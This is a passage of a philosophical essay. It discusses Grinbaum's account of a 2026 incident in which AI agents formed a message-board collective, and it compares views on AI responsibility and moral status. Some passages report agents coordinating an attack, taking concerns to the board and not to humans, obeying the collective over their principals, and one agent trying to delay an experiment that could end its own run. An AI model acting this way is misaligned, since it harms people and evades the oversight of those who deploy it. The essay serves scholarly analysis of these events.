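- It was persistent. Agents came and went, but their conventions and projects survived, and one early organiser passed a dossier of its work to another agent.
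- It was a single order with different roles inside it, including owners, coordinators, recruiters and experimenters.
- It was normatively effective, meaning that agents changed their behaviour because of what it prescribed. Some took their concerns to the message board and not to a human.

A large flea market has the first three features, so the fourth matters most, but the evidence for it is the weakest. As Grinbaum acknowledges, an agent's written reasoning may not reflect what caused its behaviour. The agents had also learned words like "commitment" and "veto" from human text, so they may merely have been writing what members of a team tend to write. Grinbaum replies that the organisation was new, even if the words were not. The exchanges support this, because one agent could invoke a promise that another had posted. It is less clear how often this happened, and some agents disobeyed.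 METR's investigators had too much material to read, so they used AI systems to help select it, and Grinbaum leaves open whether the chosen exchanges are representative.

### Authority without a person

Grinbaum uses "authority" to mean only that an agent treated a prescription from the Board as a reason to act. A gang leader has authority in this sense if the members carry out orders because the leader gave them. Legitimacy, the right to give orders, is a separate matter, and Grinbaum doesn't claim that the Board had it. He also denies that the Board was a person. An investigator may have to look at the Board's conventions and assignments, as well as an agent's own task, to understand why the agent did something, but this doesn't imply that the Board had a mind.

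This view is more complicated than the one he held with Adomaitis three years earlier, that AI systems are agents "only by projection". He argues that the order on the message board was real, not a projection, because it changed what the agents did before any journalist had heard of it. People project when they retell these events with the Board as a character that "wanted" or "decided" something, and above all when they blame it.

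He can therefore accept that the Board has a good deal of influence and still deny that it is responsible, because in his view responsibility belongs to practices of judgement and conflict resolution. Inquiries, trials and public apologies take place because somebody has suffered harm and wants to know who must answer for it. Making the agents more capable, or adding more of them, wouldn't give them a place in these proceedings.

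But the agents had something like a practice of their own. One agent reminded another of its promise and got it to comply, which is roughly what people do when they hold each other responsible. Grinbaum says that the Board's authority extended to conflict resolution and judgement. If practices are what matter, why doesn't this one count? He begins to reply in his conclusion, where he asks who must answer for what the agents did, "and to whom". An agent that kept its promise to the Board had not answered to anyone at Hugging Face. The people harmed by the attack had no part in the agents' arrangements and no way to demand anything through them. This reply makes responsibility depend on a relation to the people harmed, and Grinbaum should say so more directly.

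### The oath on Mount Hermon

The paper's title comes from the Book of the Watchers, an ancient Jewish text that forms the opening of 1 Enoch. A group of angels, the Watchers, want to descend to earth and take human wives. Their leader, Shemihazah, fears that the others will back out and that he alone will be punished for a great sin. The others propose an oath, and two hundred angels swear it on Mount Hermon.

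The oath binds the angels to the plan and spreads the liability among them. Shemihazah was already their leader, but his leadership alone did not make the others jointly responsible for the deed. Grinbaum finds the same gap between leadership and shared responsibility on the message board. The agent PHASEONE[big] sought to delegate and wasn't the main coordinator of the attack, though it handed out many assignments and would make an obvious culprit.

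No agent ever posted a message founding the Board. Grinbaum uses the term "Hermon moment" for retelling such a gradual process as if it had begun with one founding act. For example, one could say that the collective was born with the first message on the main board, a request for help, although the conventions that gave the Board its authority came later. He compares this with Rousseau's social contract, which explains what it means for many people to form one political body without assuming that they ever met to sign anything. Some such simplification is necessary because nobody can read 70,000 messages.

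When journalists write about a "rogue AI collective", they invite readers to blame the collective, and Grinbaum warns that the people who designed, deployed and supervised the agents may then receive less scrutiny. This is plausible, but he offers no evidence that it happened. The headlines of all four press reports he cites name OpenAI, so readers could hardly miss whose agents they were. The word "rogue" may still reduce scrutiny of the company somewhat, because it suggests that the agents had escaped the company's control and that the company was a kind of bystander.

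Punishment is another difference between the story of the Watchers and the incident. Shemihazah has reason to fear it, and the angels who swore the oath are later punished for what they did. Nobody has a comparable way to punish the Board.

### What the people behind the agents owe

Grinbaum holds that those who design and deploy AI systems share a political responsibility towards the people their work makes vulnerable, even when agents act together in ways no designer intended. Designers and deployers must account for their choices, even if their intentions were good. Anyone who proposes another experiment with AI agents also owes the people it could affect an explanation of what would now justify it.

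He adds that OpenAI's experimenters were subject to moral luck, an idea he takes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. However hard they tried to anticipate harm, the public judgement of their actions depends partly on results they didn't control. If two equally careless motorists glance at their phones and a child runs in front of only one of them, people will judge the one who hits the child far more severely. Similarly, if the experimenters had made the same choices but the agents had happened to do something harmless, few people outside the company would have judged the experimenters at all.

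Grinbaum uses the idea of moral luck to argue that developers must answer for what their systems do, even if they truly could not have predicted it. This is somewhat unfair, since a careful team with bad luck may be judged more harshly than a reckless team with good luck. Asking people to explain what they did is also milder than blaming or punishing them, and the 2026 paper is clearer about the duty to explain than about what should follow.

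Makers aren't responsible for every misuse of their products either. Grinbaum and Adomaitis say it would be very strange to hold a knife manufacturer responsible for stabbings. To decide whether a technology raises what they call dual-use concerns, they suggest looking for a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm through malicious or negligent use. This criterion gives some reason to expect more of an AI laboratory than of a knife manufacturer, but it doesn't show how to divide responsibility among the laboratory's engineers, managers and evaluators. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares this problem with assigning responsibility in a corporation or an aircraft's flight system, and predicts that the result will more often be a compromise among several parties than the identification of a single culprit.

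### A better organised group

Corporations are the hardest case for Grinbaum, because people already hold them responsible. Christian List (2021), a philosopher in Munich, argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that AI systems might qualify as responsible agents in the same way. He counts something as an intentional agent if it has states that represent the world, states that set its goals, and the ability to act on both. He thinks some organised groups and some AI systems meet this test.

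List's case for going further begins with the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but no individual bore legal responsibility in proportion to the disaster. List calls such a shortfall a responsibility gap and expects AI systems to produce more of them, even where every human involved was reasonably careful.

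List notes that a gap alone does not establish responsibility, since a hurricane can do great damage without being responsible for it. He therefore sets three conditions for responsibility: the agent must be able to judge its options as right or wrong and act on that judgement, have the information it needs to do so, and have control over which option it takes. A company can meet the first condition through procedures such as an ethics committee. List sees no reason in principle why an AI system could not meet all three, though in 2021 he thought existing systems did not.

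The Board would probably fail his test. Grinbaum points out that its membership kept changing, its boundaries were porous, it had no single procedure for making decisions, and nobody had a way to hold it responsible. List also says that coordinated action, such as a workers' strike, is not enough for group agency, so the two philosophers can agree about the Board. But an engineer could remove each defect Grinbaum names, for example by building a group of fifty AI agents with a fixed membership, a written charter, a binding vote, a panel of agents that reviews plans on moral grounds, and a fund to compensate anyone they harm.

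| List's condition | The Board | The imagined group |
|---|---|---|
| Moral judgement | No single procedure for reaching one | The panel can reject a plan as wrong |
| Knowledge | Scattered over 70,000 messages and files | A shared record that every agent consults |
| Control | Some agents obeyed and others did not | The vote binds all fifty |

One could dispute whether the panel's verdicts are real moral judgements, but a chatbot can already discuss the reasons for and against a plan, which is much of what List asks for. Grinbaum's complaints about loose membership and missing procedures don't apply to this group. To deny that it is responsible, he would have to rely solely on the claim that responsibility belongs to practices.

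That claim has some force here. The group could pass every test in the table and people might still have no settled way to hold it accountable. If it paid compensation from its fund, the money would have come from an owner, and the loss would matter to the owner. But people once had no way to hold a company accountable either, and they invented one, so the practice of holding someone accountable has already spread beyond individual humans.

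It also matters how practices normally take in new members. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* describes a scenario in which people treat an AI agent first as an artefact, then as a minor and only later as a responsible individual. Adults similarly give children more responsibility as the children become able to understand and control more. Abilities are therefore part of how the practice works. Grinbaum can accept this, since he says only that responsibility is not *simply* a capability. But tests of a machine's abilities would then have some bearing on whether people should ever admit it to the practice.

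His best reason for keeping machines out is the warning about scrutiny, though the 2026 paper gives it little space. List, however, says that treating an AI system as a legal person would no more absolve the people behind it than a company's legal status absolves its directors. In his view, people remain responsible so far as they knowingly operated, authorised or designed the system, and he wants rules that stop anyone from escaping responsibility because "the algorithm did it". Whether a responsible machine would in practice let its owners escape blame is an empirical question, and neither philosopher has evidence that settles it.

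However, List's fallback helps Grinbaum's case. If a system is not fit to be responsible, List would either allow it in high-stakes settings only when human legal representatives take full responsibility for it, or make its owners and operators strictly liable, so that they pay for harm even when they were not at fault. Either rule would give victims someone to claim from without making a machine responsible. Neither strict liability nor a fund owned by fifty AI agents would settle who deserves moral blame.

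Grinbaum could also reject the comparison by denying that even human groups bear moral responsibility as groups. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) notes that collective moral responsibility is contested even for human groups, and that some critics think a collective has only the combined agency of its members. He could agree with these critics without changing his account of the Board, because he doesn't claim that it was irreducible to its agents. But he would then have to say that nobody should blame the ferry company, only the people who ran it, which is harder to defend than his position on machines.

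Organisation makes much less difference to moral status. List holds that nothing matters morally for its own sake unless it has at least the potential for subjective experience, and he sees no such potential in companies or in the computers of 2021. He would give the fifty agents rights only where this served humans or other beings that matter for their own sake, much as a university has the right to sign contracts. On List's account, the group would not be a victim if its owner shut it down, even if it had been responsible for everything it did. He thinks future computers built to work like brains might be an exception.

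## How does his view differ from those of Raja Chatila and Laurence Devillers?

Grinbaum, Chatila and Devillers all hold that people must answer for what machines do, and have worked together on three committee reports about it. But they give different reasons, some of which would no longer hold if machines gained certain abilities. Chatila, a professor emeritus at Sorbonne University, has worked on mobile robots since the late 1970s. Devillers is a Paris computer scientist who studies how machines detect and imitate emotion.

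### Three joint reports

The earliest is CERNA's *Éthique de la recherche en robotique* (2014). Chatila led the working group of six, which included Devillers and Grinbaum and heard evidence from Nathalie Nevejans, who later wrote the open letter against electronic persons. Most of the advice is practical. CERNA wanted researchers to make a robot's decisions traceable, partly so that people could divide responsibility after an accident. It also warned that someone who operates an armed or surgical robot through a screen may feel less responsible for the result. It mentioned practical difficulties with programs meant to follow moral rules, such as telling a combatant from a civilian, but raised no objection in principle.

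CNPEN's *Ethical Issues of Conversational Agents* (2021) takes a firmer position. Devillers and Grinbaum were its co-rapporteurs, in charge of preparing the opinion, and Chatila belonged to the working group. CNPEN says that a machine is not a moral agent and that people should not consider it a person. It holds that the user, the manufacturer, the developer and the "trainer" who selects the data share responsibility in proportions that depend on the case, though developers and manufacturers always bear some. If a chatbot tells a lie, CNPEN thinks people should judge what the manufacturer did to prevent it.

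CNPEN accepts some projection. A "virtual nurse" may get patients to follow a treatment partly because they respond to it as they would to a nurse. But users should never perceive a chatbot as a responsible person, "even by projection", so manufacturers should make chatbots less like people and warn users about the effect. Otherwise, the committee feared, uncontrollable new agents might emerge that ignored existing norms. The events on the message board in 2026 make that fear seem more plausible.

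The opinion also touches on moral status. About 100 people and institutions answered a public consultation. Some thought that insulting a chatbot was no worse than insulting a refrigerator, and others thought it degraded the person doing the insulting, but neither group saw the chatbot as a victim. CNPEN advised that chatbots should not return insults or report them to an authority, which fits Grinbaum's dislike of informers. It also noted that, for the philosopher Gilbert Simondon, treating a technical object as an individual gives it dignity, so wiping the memory of a chatbot with a name could become morally awkward. The committee left that problem open.

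All three were co-rapporteurs of CNPEN's *Ethical Issues of Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2023), which is the closest thing to a joint statement. It distinguishes between the knowledge, emotions and moral qualities that people project onto a language model. The model "never becomes a moral agent" and by its nature cannot bear responsibility. CNPEN assigns legal accountability to the companies that provide the underlying models and to those that deploy applications built on them, and extends moral responsibility to the designers and developers. The committee also wanted the law to require watermarks, citing Grinbaum and Adomaitis's paper.

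A committee opinion cannot show which arguments each member finds convincing. The main argument for the strong word "never" in the 2023 opinion is that language models process numbers without understanding what words mean. Chatila and Grinbaum have both made this argument under their own names, but Chatila relies on it much more.

### Chatila: a calculation is not a deliberation

Chatila (2022), in *Calcul algorithmique, responsabilité humaine*, asks whether AI methods can be responsible for their results. He begins by describing how a learning program adjusts numerical weights until it classifies its training examples well enough, then compares new data with the resulting statistical model. The data mean nothing to the machine, which processes a photograph as a set of measured values. The designer knows what the values stand for, and the user interprets the result.

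Moral deliberation, he continues, starts from concepts such as human dignity and responsibility, which only humans can understand and nobody can express mathematically. A machine's output comes either from an algorithm that people wrote or from a statistical model, so it is a calculation and not a deliberation. He therefore calls the idea of an artificial moral agent "un non-sens", which is a stronger claim than saying that nobody has built one yet.

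Chatila's discussion of bias makes clearer what he thinks is missing. If a company favoured men for years, accurate data about its hiring will contain that preference, and a system trained on the data will keep applying it. A human recruiter who knows the history can decide to compensate for it. Chatila admits that another recruiter might do the opposite, but then at least decisions vary, whereas the system is always biased in the same direction. The example was more persuasive before language models. A developer can now ask a model to consider past discrimination, and it will produce a decent argument for compensating. Chatila would have to say that the model is still only correlating words, so his argument would depend again on his claim about meaning.

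He gives a second criterion in the chapter's conclusion. Humans are responsible for their acts because they can decide for themselves what goals to pursue and how, and an artificial agent can do neither. This criterion is separate from the first, since one can imagine a machine that understood everything but pursued only the goals people gave it, or one that kept changing its goals without understanding any of them.

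Chatila has kept to this position. His slides for a November 2025 talk, *Enjeux éthiques de l'Intelligence Artificielle générative pour la recherche scientifique* (Chatila, 2025), still list the absence of meaning and of reasoning, "despite appearances", among the limits of generative AI. He cites an experiment in which models that write out intermediate steps did better than ordinary ones on moderately hard puzzles, but both kinds failed beyond a certain difficulty. This is poor evidence that models don't reason, because people also fail at puzzles that are too hard for them, and models have become much better at reasoning since then. His claim about meaning does not depend on test scores, which makes it hard to say what evidence would count against it.

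In the article *Anthropomorphisme*, Nahon, Khamassi and colleagues, including Chatila, consider whether behaviour could be such evidence. They apply four common arguments for animal minds to AI. The argument from evolution fails at once, and those from brain structure and from our inability to prove that other humans have minds carry over only weakly. The argument from behaviour carries over best, because assuming that a chess program "wants" to take a piece can help a player predict its moves. They reply that nothing in how these systems are built or work justifies attributing intentions or emotions to them, but concede that knowing the design does not explain the behaviour of the most advanced systems. It seems rash to be so sure what a system lacks when knowing its design leaves much of its behaviour unexplained.

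Nahon and colleagues call attributing moral status to AI systems unfounded "to this day", which is more cautious than calling it nonsense. They also warn that blaming a machine can distract attention from its designers and users, as Grinbaum does about the "rogue AI collective". They explain better than he does why people see human minds in things, drawing on the psychologist Nicholas Epley. Epley says people do this because humans are what they know best, because they want to predict and influence what happens around them, and because they are lonely.

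### Devillers: what the machine does to its user

In October 2018, Devillers told members of the French parliament who were preparing a revision of the bioethics law that she was "obviously opposed" to legal personality for robots (Assemblée nationale, *Audition de Mme Laurence Devillers*, 2018). She said that a machine "learns by itself" only because a person has written the algorithm and supplied labels or rewards. She added that its behaviour may be unpredictable, but that the unpredictability doesn't come from any conscious or intentional part of the machine.

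Devillers also objected that somebody would have to put up money for each robot, which large companies could afford and start-ups could not, and that people would still have to change a robot's code after it caused damage. The second objection is a good one against Bensoussan's scheme, because a robot with its own capital might pay the victim and then cause the same damage again. Devillers preferred to hold designers responsible, along with users when a machine keeps learning from them, much as an owner can train a dog to bite.

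Devillers did not discuss moral agency by name at the hearing. She came closest when she said that a machine is only a machine because it has no *conatus*, no appetite for life. One can take it apart and put it back together, she said, and it "lives again" in a machine's sense. Appetite for life would be far too broad a criterion of responsibility, since cats and toddlers have it too. It fits moral status better, because a being that wants to go on living has something to lose. It may also be hard to apply. One agent on the 2026 message board tried to delay an experiment that could end its own run, and Devillers would need a way to tell such behaviour from a real appetite for life.

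Her main concern, however, was the people who use these machines. She had run experiments with older patients at the Broca hospital and in retirement homes, and she told the deputies at the Assemblée nationale how strongly people project human abilities onto robots. She said that if the same software is put into a piece of furniture, a shiny robot like R2-D2 and a robot that looks human, the humanlike robot will seem the most intelligent, though she gave no figures. Owners of robot vacuum cleaners had written to ask her what the robot was thinking when it stopped in the middle of the living room.

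Some companies exploit this tendency. Devillers described Gatebox, a Japanese device with a hologram of a young woman that calls its owner "darling" and texts him while he is at work. She also mentioned an Amazon patent for detecting when isolated people are sad to target them with marketing, which she called unbearable. She was studying how machines "nudge" people, or gently steer their choices, for instance by pressing them to talk about things they would not have brought up.

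Her remedies included machines that present themselves as machines, machines that disconnect after a set time, and lessons in which children take simple robots apart. She also wanted an observatory to study how people use robots. Six years later, *Le phénomène d'attachement aux robots dits « sociaux »* (2024), an opinion from COMETS, the ethics committee of France's national research centre, also recommended one. Chatila was in the working group, and the opinion cites Devillers's book *Les robots émotionnels*. COMETS was worried about dependence, manipulation and isolation, but said that the effects of attachment were unknown and called for large, long-term studies.

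### Where they part

Suppose a lonely widower talks to a chatbot every evening, and it persuades him to buy an expensive subscription. Chatila would say that the chatbot calculated a reply and that the people behind it are responsible. Grinbaum would worry that the widower, or his angry children, will treat the chatbot as somebody who has behaved well or badly. Devillers would object to the company building a product that makes lonely people attached to it, even if the whole family knew that the chatbot was not a moral agent.

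These concerns are compatible, and a good regulator would probably share all three. But the arguments behind them are not equally secure. Here is roughly how each would fare if machines, or people's treatment of them, changed:

| Change | Chatila | Devillers | Grinbaum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine understands its data | Loses his first criterion | Weakened, if understanding brings intention | Weakens his 2017 lecture, but not his appeal to practices |
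| A machine sets its own goals | Loses his second criterion | Weakened, since she traces its behaviour to people | Unaffected |
| A machine wants to go on existing | Unaffected | Loses her point about *conatus* | Unaffected |
| People start holding machines to account | Unaffected: people would be mistaken | Unaffected, for the same reason | Needs a further argument |

Grinbaum's position looks the safest in every row of the table except the last, where his appeal to practices becomes a weakness. If a society put robots on trial, Chatila could say that it had misunderstood what robots are. Grinbaum could not say this as easily, because his view relies on the society's practices.

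### The car dilemma again

The difference between Chatila and Grinbaum affects how they treat the case of a self-driving car that must hit one person or another. Chatila doubts that the dilemma means much in real life. He argues that the car's AI system could not deliberate about it, because whatever the car does will come from a program or a statistical model. On this view, a random draw would be one more instruction that people had written, and it could not remove guilt from the machine because the machine would have none.

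Chatila's answer is philosophically neater. It also makes the extra deaths Grinbaum accepts seem hard to justify as a way of correcting other people's mistake about machines. But an engineer still has to program the car to do something, and knowing that it cannot deliberate does not settle what. Chatila discusses safety standards and certification for AI systems in transport, which should make such accidents rarer but do not determine what the car should do in one. Grinbaum's draw at least gives the engineer an instruction, and it is a reasonable one when the choice is between two strangers.

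Their remedies for biased data also differ. Grinbaum uses chance to cut the link between the data and the decision, while Chatila wants a human who can deliberate. In hiring, Chatila is clearly right, because a lottery would remove the prejudice but also ignore the applicants' qualifications. When a car has half a second to act, no human can deliberate, so people have to do so beforehand, when they choose the program. Chatila could accept a random draw if that deliberation led to it, provided nobody claimed that the draw made the car innocent.

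### If agents change their own goals

Grinbaum thinks that groups of AI agents may start to change their own goals, as the agents on the message board seemed to do when they took up shared projects. By Chatila's second criterion, people are responsible because they set their own goals and choose the means. If a group of agents starts doing something similar, the criterion seems to suggest that the group is responsible. Grinbaum avoids this problem because he ties responsibility to practices, not capabilities.

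Chatila's earlier work makes the problem worse. In the 2014 report, his working group defined a robot as a machine whose goals usually come from a human but "can also be determined by the robot itself", perhaps in response to events. Eight years later he wrote that artificial agents cannot decide on their own goals. The two statements conflict unless "goal" means something different in each.

In an interview with the Carnegie Council, Chatila says that engineers call a robot autonomous when it works on its own once they have designed it, and that philosophers mean something different by the word. A robot on Mars that goes around a rock has chosen a route nobody gave it, but it has not chosen to explore Mars. Chatila could probably say that the agents' new goals were like the robot's route, because they were intermediate aims that arose from training, instructions and the messages the agents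 read. He could also say that no agent had considered whether these aims were worth pursuing.

His further reply about the group is that the agent that wrote of obeying the collective was taking its goal from others, which is close to the opposite of setting its own. The collective need not have decided anything either, just as a shoal of fish changes direction without deliberating. CERNA compares such shoals to swarms of simple robots that clean an area together through local interactions, so that their collective behaviour seems intelligent.

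The swarm comparison works less well for agents that exchanged promises and objections in words, which fish do not do. The reply about intermediate aims is better but incomplete. People's goals also come from upbringing, instruction and reading, so outside causes alone cannot disqualify a machine's goals. Chatila has to add that people understand their goals and can judge whether they are worth having. His second criterion then depends on the first, and his argument rests almost entirely on the claim that nothing means anything to a machine.
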